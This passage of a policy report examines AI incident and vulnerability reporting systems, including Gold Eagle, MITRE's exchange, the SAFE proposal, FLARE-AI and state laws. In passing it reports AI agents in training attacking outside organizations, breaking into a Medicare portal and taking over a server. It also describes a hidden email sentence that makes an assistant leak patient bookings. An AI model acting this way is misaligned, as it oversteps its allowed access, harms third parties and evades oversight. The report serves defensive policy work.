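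The Treasury runs the clearinghouse with CISA and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. At the launch, the administration had not specified who would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The White House also declined to name the companies involved, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). One participant, WaterISAC, told water utilities in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it is taking part and that its members can apply by email to join directly. Small utilities can therefore get the warnings through their ISAC without applying themselves.

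### One vulnerability report, step by step

Published accounts differ on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE, an existing reporting platform. In July, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle. A month later, CISA said that Gold Eagle screens reports before they reach VINCE. CISA's account is probably more reliable because it is more recent and the agency helps run the system.

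Suppose the hospital hires a security firm, which uses a language model to search the code of an open-source X-ray scheduling program. The model finds that a stranger can read the schedule without logging in.

1. **Intake.** The firm checks that the flaw is real and submits it to Gold Eagle.
2. **Screening.** Gold Eagle tests whether the report is valid and looks for duplicates. If two other hospitals' scanners found the same flaw that week, the program's maintainers should get one report instead of three.
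3. **Disclosure.** According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE. There a coordinator contacts the maintainers in private and judges how urgent the flaw is.
4. **Repair.** The maintainers write a patch. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would help to prioritize and fix vulnerabilities.
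5. **Distribution.** Gold Eagle tells operators about the patch. In July its administrators were still building a system that could do this without leaking the flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The third step depends on people. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, built VINCE and has used it since 2020. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Software can remove duplicates in seconds, but reports still reach maintainers late if they have to wait for a coordinator.

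CISA planned to move its own disclosure cases to a successor, VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, VINCE-NT would launch on 17 September 2026, and all reports to CISA would have to go through it after 17 November. A firm following instructions from July could therefore send its report to the wrong place.

The older form also lets CERT/CC give reporters' contact details to the software's maker unless they object, which might surprise the hospital. Reporters may use a pseudonym. Most researchers want the credit, but a hospital admitting that its patients' X-ray schedule is open to strangers would rather stay anonymous, so it should let the security firm report under the firm's name.

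### Protection for the finder, and the doubts about Gold Eagle

Legal protection for reports to Gold Eagle is uncertain. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 Act. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns companies not to assume that sending a report through a university-run platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. If CISA operates VINCE-NT itself, that question should be largely settled. The firm also suggests looking into a separate federal program that protects information about critical infrastructure from public-records requests and regulators.

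Researchers who find flaws in other people's software have even less legal protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but K&L Gates points out that this policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or affect state law, and that any administration can change it. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could make companies hesitate, especially while a flaw has no fix.

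Some experts doubt that the government should run a clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have started their own projects to coordinate responses to vulnerabilities. Moussouris was more positive, but she argued that such work depends on trust, which researchers have built with CERT/CC over decades and have never had with the Treasury. She also warned that a single collection of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

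The best argument for Gold Eagle is that the government can help after somebody finds a flaw. It knows which weaknesses foreign spies and criminals are looking for, and it can reach a water utility that doesn't read security blogs. Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, thought most people would still report flaws to the software's maker first, but he saw an important role for the government in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it.

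The Ray case supports Lorenc. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't require them, so it couldn't have ordered Anyscale to add a permission check. But it could have told hospitals and utilities to take the job interface off the internet while the flaw was still in dispute.

Gold Eagle improves one branch of the playbook, the separate process for new vulnerabilities, by taking over sorting that CISA has fewer people to do. It helps less with incidents, because two reports of the same kind of break-in are evidence of a campaign and an analyst needs both, whereas a maintainer can ignore a duplicate report of the same missing check.

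### Agents that act outside their instructions

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. This is the kind of event that CISA's playbook handles worst. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Since an executive order of 2026, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, regardless of how capable a system is.

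According to ExecutiveGov, the practices apply when an agent's actions undermine the rules, controls or safeguards that limit its task or keep people in charge. Unlike the playbook's definition of an incident, which depends on the target, this one depends on what the agent did. The Medicare break-in would therefore qualify even though the portal was an ordinary website. Anthropic's cases are slightly harder to classify, because somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake and the agents didn't have to break out. The agents still attacked organizations outside the exercise, so a careful developer would treat these cases as covered.

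The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. One practice is to confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work. If OpenAI had followed it in July, it would have had to check whether its agents could reach the internet another way before restarting its cybersecurity tests.

The reporting phase includes notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's summary doesn't specify which office to notify, a deadline, or any legal protection for a developer that reports. A lawyer would ask about protection first, because voluntary guidance can't create immunity and the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover an agent's unprovoked misbehavior.

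The three agencies could settle the first two points without new legislation by naming one contact and asking for a call within, say, a day of discovery. The call could be short, since the government needs only the victim's name and how the agent got in right away, and can wait for an explanation of why the agent did it.

Notifying the government also doesn't necessarily warn other developers. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had publicly announced one. If OpenAI had told only an official, Anthropic would have depended on that official to pass the news on. MITRE's exchange at least has a stated process for passing one company's report to the others. The practices cover only training and evaluation, so they give the hospital no guidance when its appointment assistant tries to log in to the payroll server.

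### NIST's plans for sharing

NIST may fill some of these gaps later. Its Internal Report 8621 summarizes a workshop on 14 May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants, and describes the agency's next steps. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. The agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. If the guide covered both, a hospital whose X-ray software started missing tumors could consult it before knowing whether anyone had sabotaged the model.

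NIST also plans to examine how organizations should share technical evidence about AI incidents and the context needed to interpret it. This could lead to changes in SP 800-150, its guide to sharing cyber threat information. The agency wants to set up a community of interest whose members would exchange lessons and perhaps rehearse incidents together. That sounds more like a regular discussion group than a channel for urgent warnings, though CISA's exercises showed that such meetings can help participants make useful contacts.

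Workshop participants also said that keeping an agent's prompts and tool-use records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has not yet resolved the problem.

According to ExecutiveGov, participants also asked for common reporting formats and for contracts that require vendors to notify customers of incidents. The contracts may be the most practical idea in the report. MITRE and CISA rely on companies to report voluntarily, but a hospital can refuse to buy X-ray software unless the supplier agrees to report any tampering within three days and to keep the relevant logs. A large hospital chain could insist on this today, but a small one would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so it would benefit if NIST published a model clause.

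The report sets no deadlines for any of this work.

### SAFE, and whether MITRE got there first

In February 2026, Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry wouldn't feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group led by NVIDIA, proposed such a group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that over 120 organizations are behind the plan.

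The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, argued for SAFE in a blog post the same day, writing that there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures". But 22 months earlier, MITRE had opened its confidential exchange, which accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks.

The claim therefore depends on the words "broadly adopted". Without figures from MITRE, outsiders can't show that companies widely adopted its exchange, and the lack of any mention of it during that summer's agent breaches suggests that they didn't. "Community" narrows the claim further, since MITRE alone decides who may join. The Linux Foundation's sentence is probably true as worded, but it would leave a newcomer thinking that nobody had tried to build such an exchange. SAFE's backers would do well to ask MITRE's contributors, and the companies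 that stayed away, what discouraged them.

Several of the draft's principles do answer weaknesses in MITRE's design:

- **Near misses.** SAFE would ask for them by name, which MITRE doesn't do.
- **Causes other than attackers.** Reviews would cover the model and its safeguards, tools, monitoring, suppliers and human operators. That would leave room for a cause such as OpenAI's impossible tasks.
- **Governance.** An independent body would represent different parts of the industry, and no single vendor could control the findings. NVIDIA sells chips to much of that industry, so this promise is worth writing into the rules early.
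- **Published results.** SAFE could release tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use. A small hospital with no incident to trade would get something from it.

The draft also calls for timely notification of affected organizations, which neither MITRE nor CISA asks of contributors. The published principles do not define "timely", so it is unclear whether this requirement would have made OpenAI report the Medicare break-in sooner.

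SAFE's protection would come from confidentiality and a promise to focus on learning instead of blame. The plan leaves existing legal and regulatory duties in place, since a private group can't excuse a member from a disclosure law or stop a regulator from acting.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that existing ways of disclosing vulnerabilities don't suit agents, since a model that uses access it shouldn't have leaves "no patch to issue". He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports. He is right about near misses but overstates how much agent incidents differ from ordinary flaws. Anthropic's agents reached the internet through a connection that somebody should have closed, and OpenAI's took over a server through a flaw that its maker could repair. Both problems could be fixed, even if nobody could patch the models' tendency to look for them.

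In August, SAFE consisted of this draft and an open request for proposals on how to develop it. Supporting a draft requires very little of a company, so the list of 120 names doesn't show how many of those companies would give legal approval for a first report.

### One report for several recipients

Many AI flaws affect several companies' models at once, but a person who finds one usually has to report it to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The open-source system lets anyone prepare one report and address it to everyone concerned. They surveyed twelve existing reporting systems and found wide differences in scope, length, and rules on anonymity and disclosure. They estimate that warning a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms.

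Suppose the hospital discovers that a sentence hidden in a patient's email makes its appointment assistant reveal other patients' bookings, and that the same sentence works on two other companies' models. In FLARE-AI, the administrator first answers a few questions that classify the problem, so she doesn't have to decide whether it is a vulnerability or an incident. At this stage, FLARE-AI also directs anyone with child sexual abuse material to the authorities and refuses to accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime whatever the reason.

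She then fills in six required fields and can continue along an optional path of up to 30 fields, seeing only the questions that apply to her case. FLARE-AI uses her answers to select the likely recipients, which in this case are the three developers, perhaps CISA or CERT/CC, and a public database such as AVID. She decides which of them should receive the report and downloads a machine-readable copy.

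The last step, delivery, was mostly missing at launch. FLARE-AI produced the list of recipients and the file, but it could send reports only to what Zhu and colleagues call "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They don't say which ones. They list organizations they consulted, including Anthropic, Google, MITRE, CERT and Hugging Face, but advising on a form is a smaller commitment than reading the reports. Until more organizations agree to receive them, the administrator would still have to email most of the copies herself, though she would have to write the report only once.

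Even the demo improves on the playbook. It accepts a report before anyone knows whether somebody attacked the system, and its six required fields are much less likely than CISA's long checklist to deter a hospital administrator. FLARE-AI would also suit a report about the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. It is less useful for reporting the stranger's job in the Ray queue, since Ray isn't a general-purpose AI system.

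The more recipients a report has, the harder it is to keep confidential. If each of ten recipients had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking an unfixed flaw, the probability of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Public databases are also meant to publish the reports they receive. The administrator can lower the risk of a leak by choosing fewer recipients, but that choice is the main protection Zhu and colleagues describe. They don't mention sanitizing reports or setting common rules for recipients.

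Reporting the hidden sentence is worth the risk, because three developers need to know about it and other attackers may find it anyway. The hospital should leave out of its report which patients' bookings were exposed and how long nobody noticed. It could send those details to MITRE, where only MITRE would see the hospital's name, and might learn about other hospitals' experiences in return, which FLARE-AI does not offer.

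## What the two designs suggest for wider AI incident reporting

Anyone who builds a general reporting system for AI will face many of the same decisions MITRE and CISA faced, though neither set out to build one.

| | MITRE initiative | CISA's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Anyone, though CISA designed it around JCDC partners |
| Who receives | MITRE, then the organizations it admits | CISA, then companies, agencies and foreign partners, as far as the TLP color allows |
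| What counts | Attacks, accidents and red-teaming exercises | Attacks, attempts, suspicious activity and vulnerabilities, but not safety failures |
| Protection of identity | MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes reports | CISA removes victims' identities, and reporters can ask for unattributed sharing |
| What the reporter gets back | Consideration for membership | Feedback on request, but without a promise |
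| Legal protection | The 2015 Act, for cyber threat information only | The same, plus protection from public-records requests, loss of privilege and use by regulators |
| Public evidence of use | No figures | No figures |

Both designs depend on voluntary reports to a body whose role isn't to punish the reporter, and both share some of what they learn only within a group. They differ mainly in scope, since only MITRE accepts reports of accidents. Without usage figures, we can't tell from the designs alone whether these were good choices, but other industries have decades of experience with the same questions.

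### Evidence from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) covers incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim used a starting set of articles to find safety-critical industries with robust reporting, then picked particular systems within each industry to compare. A longer version (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives more detail on several of the cases.

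Studying established systems is a sensible way to learn how they work, but it can't show how much safer they made anyone, because the sample includes no industry without robust reporting. Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits, and they acknowledge that some other policy might work better. They also warn that lessons from their American cases may not apply in other countries.

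A more important limit here is that Wei and Heim exclude security incidents, in which an outsider compromises an AI system and which CISA designed the playbook to address. Their findings therefore apply more directly to the accidents MITRE accepts than to the attacks that MITRE and CISA mostly had in mind.

### A recipient that can't punish

A company will probably say more to a body that can't fine it. Wei and Heim found that non-regulators usually run systems meant for learning, while regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file by law. Few systems do both, since the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reporters. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

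The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is separate from the ASIAS exchange that MITRE runs, is the usual model. The FAA, which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA because NASA isn't their regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. People in aviation have sent in over two million reports since 1975.

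But NASA also runs a similar system for American railroads, and only 23 of about 800 railroad companies (about 3 percent) joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. So having a neutral organization receive the reports isn't enough to get most companies to participate.

Wei and Heim attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in its design. MITRE and CISA each involved only part of the AI industry, and a wider system would need to start with both the developers and the organizations that use their models. The railroads' departures also suggest that contributors will want to see results.

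MITRE has no regulatory power, so if a developer ignores a dangerous fault, MITRE can only tell other people about it. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators improves product safety, and they suggest building separate systems for learning and for accountability. Separating them seems right, because MITRE could keep receiving candid accounts from companies while a regulator received a shorter report of any serious injury.

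AI may still be a harder case than aviation. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The close relationship with industry that helped the FAA could also lead an AI agency to protect the companies it is supposed to watch.

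### Security or harm

There is a good case for CISA's narrow scope. *Position* argues that general AI safety frameworks are inadequate for describing security incidents. Wei and Heim add that security and safety reports need different handling. Details of an unfixed vulnerability can help an attacker, whereas other companies need details of a safety hazard to avoid it. Engineers can also patch many security flaws, but they may not be able to remove a model's tendency to give bad advice.

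These are better reasons for handling the reports separately than for refusing some of them. As the X-ray example showed, a hospital may not know at first whether it has been sabotaged or has bought a bad model. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows one way to handle such cases. According to Wei and Heim, it takes reports of environmental damage, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single point of contact, then passes each one to the right agency, so the caller doesn't have to know which agency that is.

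American cybersecurity has no such contact point. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 incident reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. A separate AI safety form for each agency would add to the duplication.

A wider system would also have to decide whether to collect near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar, a system that records only injuries would miss most of the incidents that could help prevent them.

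Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to harmful events for AI, though. At 300 to 1, an office that handled ten harmful events a week could receive 3,000 reports of near misses. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can make the useful reports hard to find. The office could ask for reports of near misses only where a person, or luck, was the last thing that prevented serious harm.

### Duties and deadlines

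MITRE and CISA both chose voluntary reporting several months after two researchers had argued that it wouldn't be enough. In March 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a combined system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others. Members of the public could also report incidents, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant ones.

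Dixon and Frase based this on evidence from other sectors. In healthcare, voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. In cybersecurity, the US government was already moving from voluntary standards to legal duties in selected areas. They found no significant legislative effort to do the same for AI.

In September 2024 a House committee approved a bill that, according to IT Brew, would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and consider whether voluntary reporting was needed. MITRE's Liaghati welcomed the bill, which would not have required companies to report anything. It never became law.

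The strongest argument for requiring companies to report incidents is that they otherwise stay silent when it suits them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) main database come from medical device makers that have to file them. They also cite a study by Kesari that found consumers made 10.1 percent fewer complaints of identity theft, on average, when companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report.

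The wording of a reporting duty affects what companies report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers used vague federal rules in a similar way, denying that faults were safety defects, and one later recalled its cars for those same faults.

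Mandatory reporting has drawbacks too. Wei and Heim note that companies may keep fewer records if they expect an opponent in court to read them, which would leave less evidence for investigating an AI failure. Most legal reporting duties also cover only severe harm, so they exclude the near misses and minor faults that voluntary systems can collect.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting work better together. A law could require companies to file a short report of any death or serious injury within days and let them add an explanation later, while reporting of less serious incidents stayed voluntary. The early report helps protect other potential victims, and the later deadline for the explanation gives engineers time to find the cause.

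### The duties lawmakers have imposed

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before MITRE or CISA acted. Under them, companies must report illegal content to the government, a requirement that serves censorship at least as much as safety.

The European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that Article 73 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report to the AI Office. In November 2025, Wei and Heim described the Article 73 duty as still awaiting implementation.

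*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also wrongly claims that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI incident reporting or encouraged voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim had already listed China, California and South Korea among the places with mandates, and CISA had been encouraging voluntary reports through its playbook for 16 months.

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, published by Counsel Stack, requires developers of these models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell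 an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), such incidents include a catastrophic risk that comes to pass and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

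California has also shown that mandatory reporting can be confidential. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state must consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them with the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized annual summary, which will give lawmakers the kind of overview that neither MITRE nor CISA has published.

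A developer can meet its duty under the California law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as being at least roughly as strict as its own rules. If the developer then fails to follow that guidance, it violates California law. CISA's playbook couldn't qualify now because it has no deadline. If CISA added one, its voluntary guidance might gain some legal force.

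New York's RAISE Act takes effect next, on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it applies to developers of the most capable models, so neither law puts a duty on the hospitals and banks that use them.

### Lessons for members or for everyone

Closed groups encourage members to speak frankly and keep details of unfixed vulnerabilities from attackers, but they leave out organizations such as a hospital that has no incident to share in exchange for membership.

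Aviation avoids much of this problem by publishing findings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams at the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents and publish detailed accounts. Wei and Heim note that the board cannot regulate, and that companies cooperate partly to learn what it finds. Companies can therefore benefit from taking part even though the findings eventually become public.

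Public AI databases can't yet do the same. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that they cover many industries and have no comparable investigators. According to Dixon and Frase, the AI Incident Database relies on media reports that members of the public submit. A journalist can learn that a chatbot gave a patient bad advice, but usually can't learn which version of the model gave it, what instructions the hospital had added, or how often it happened.

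Publishing more reports wouldn't fill these gaps, because somebody has to investigate the failure, work out a remedy and check whether it worked. Wei and Heim found that this process is still immature in AI, where researchers haven't agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents.

A wider system could keep each report confidential but publish what was learned from it. ASRS already issues regular feedback on hazards while protecting the people who reported them, and SAFE's draft also provides for publishing some results. MITRE or CISA could wait to publish a vulnerability until a fix was available, but there is much less reason to delay for a safety hazard, since no attacker is looking for a way to use it.

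### A triage tool that gives dangerous advice

Suppose the hospital uses an AI tool to ask patients about their symptoms and tell them how soon they need care. A woman reports jaw pain, nausea and exhaustion, and the tool advises her to see a dentist next week. A nurse who happens to read the conversation recognizes the signs of a heart attack and calls an ambulance. The nurse then checks the last 2,000 conversations and finds three more women who got similar advice, though nobody had tampered with the tool.

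Once the hospital had ruled out sabotage, the case would fall outside CISA's playbook, and the 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect a report of it.

MITRE would probably accept the report as an accident and might pass an anonymized version to the receiver community, but a bank that received it could do nothing with it. Hospitals running the same tool need the warning most, and MITRE hasn't said that it would look for them or contact the supplier.

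The new laws wouldn't help much. Four bad answers are far below California's reporting threshold, and the duty to report falls on the model's developer. The hospital could still report as a member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers. In the European Union, a triage tool would probably count as high-risk, but a mistake that a nurse caught in time might not count as a serious incident. If the tool is legally a medical device, its American manufacturer may already have to report the malfunction to the FDA.

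In practice, the hospital would probably call the supplier. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent told a government agency. Calling the supplier is a reasonable first step because the supplier knows who else uses the tool, but it also has a commercial reason to fix the fault quietly.

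A wider system would have to add several things to what MITRE and CISA offer:

- **A single place to report.** The nurse should be able to describe what happened without deciding whether it was an attack, an accident or a device malfunction. Staff there would alert the supplier and the medical regulator, and CISA if they found signs of tampering. FLARE-AI's form could do some of this sorting.
- **Questions about care and use.** The report should give the symptoms, the tool's advice, the correct advice, the version, and the number of conversations checked. Four bad answers in 2,000 is a rate of 0.2 percent, while four in 100,000 would be 0.004 percent. Without the totals, a popular tool could look more dangerous than a bad one.
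- **An investigator with access to the model.** Someone should enter the same symptoms again and change only the patient's sex. If men are sent to the emergency room and women to the dentist, the fault may lie in the model. If the fault disappears without the hospital's own instructions, other hospitals may be safe.
- **A duty on the supplier.** Once it knows that the tool can miss heart attacks, the supplier should have to warn every hospital that uses it within a day or two, even before it understands why. The nurse's own report could stay voluntary.
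- **Protection for the report.** In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in court couldn't obtain the reports. The law could protect the report while leaving patients free to sue over the advice and to use the original medical records.
- **A public warning.** It should name the tool and the version but not the hospital. The supplier will object, but a small hospital can't check whether it has the same problem if the warning doesn't identify the product.

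MITRE's initiative would be easier to extend in this direction than CISA's playbook, because CISA's staff, checklist and legal protections are all designed for cyber threats. MITRE would still need clinicians who can recognize a dangerous answer, suppliers willing to let investigators test their models, and a law requiring those suppliers to warn their customers.
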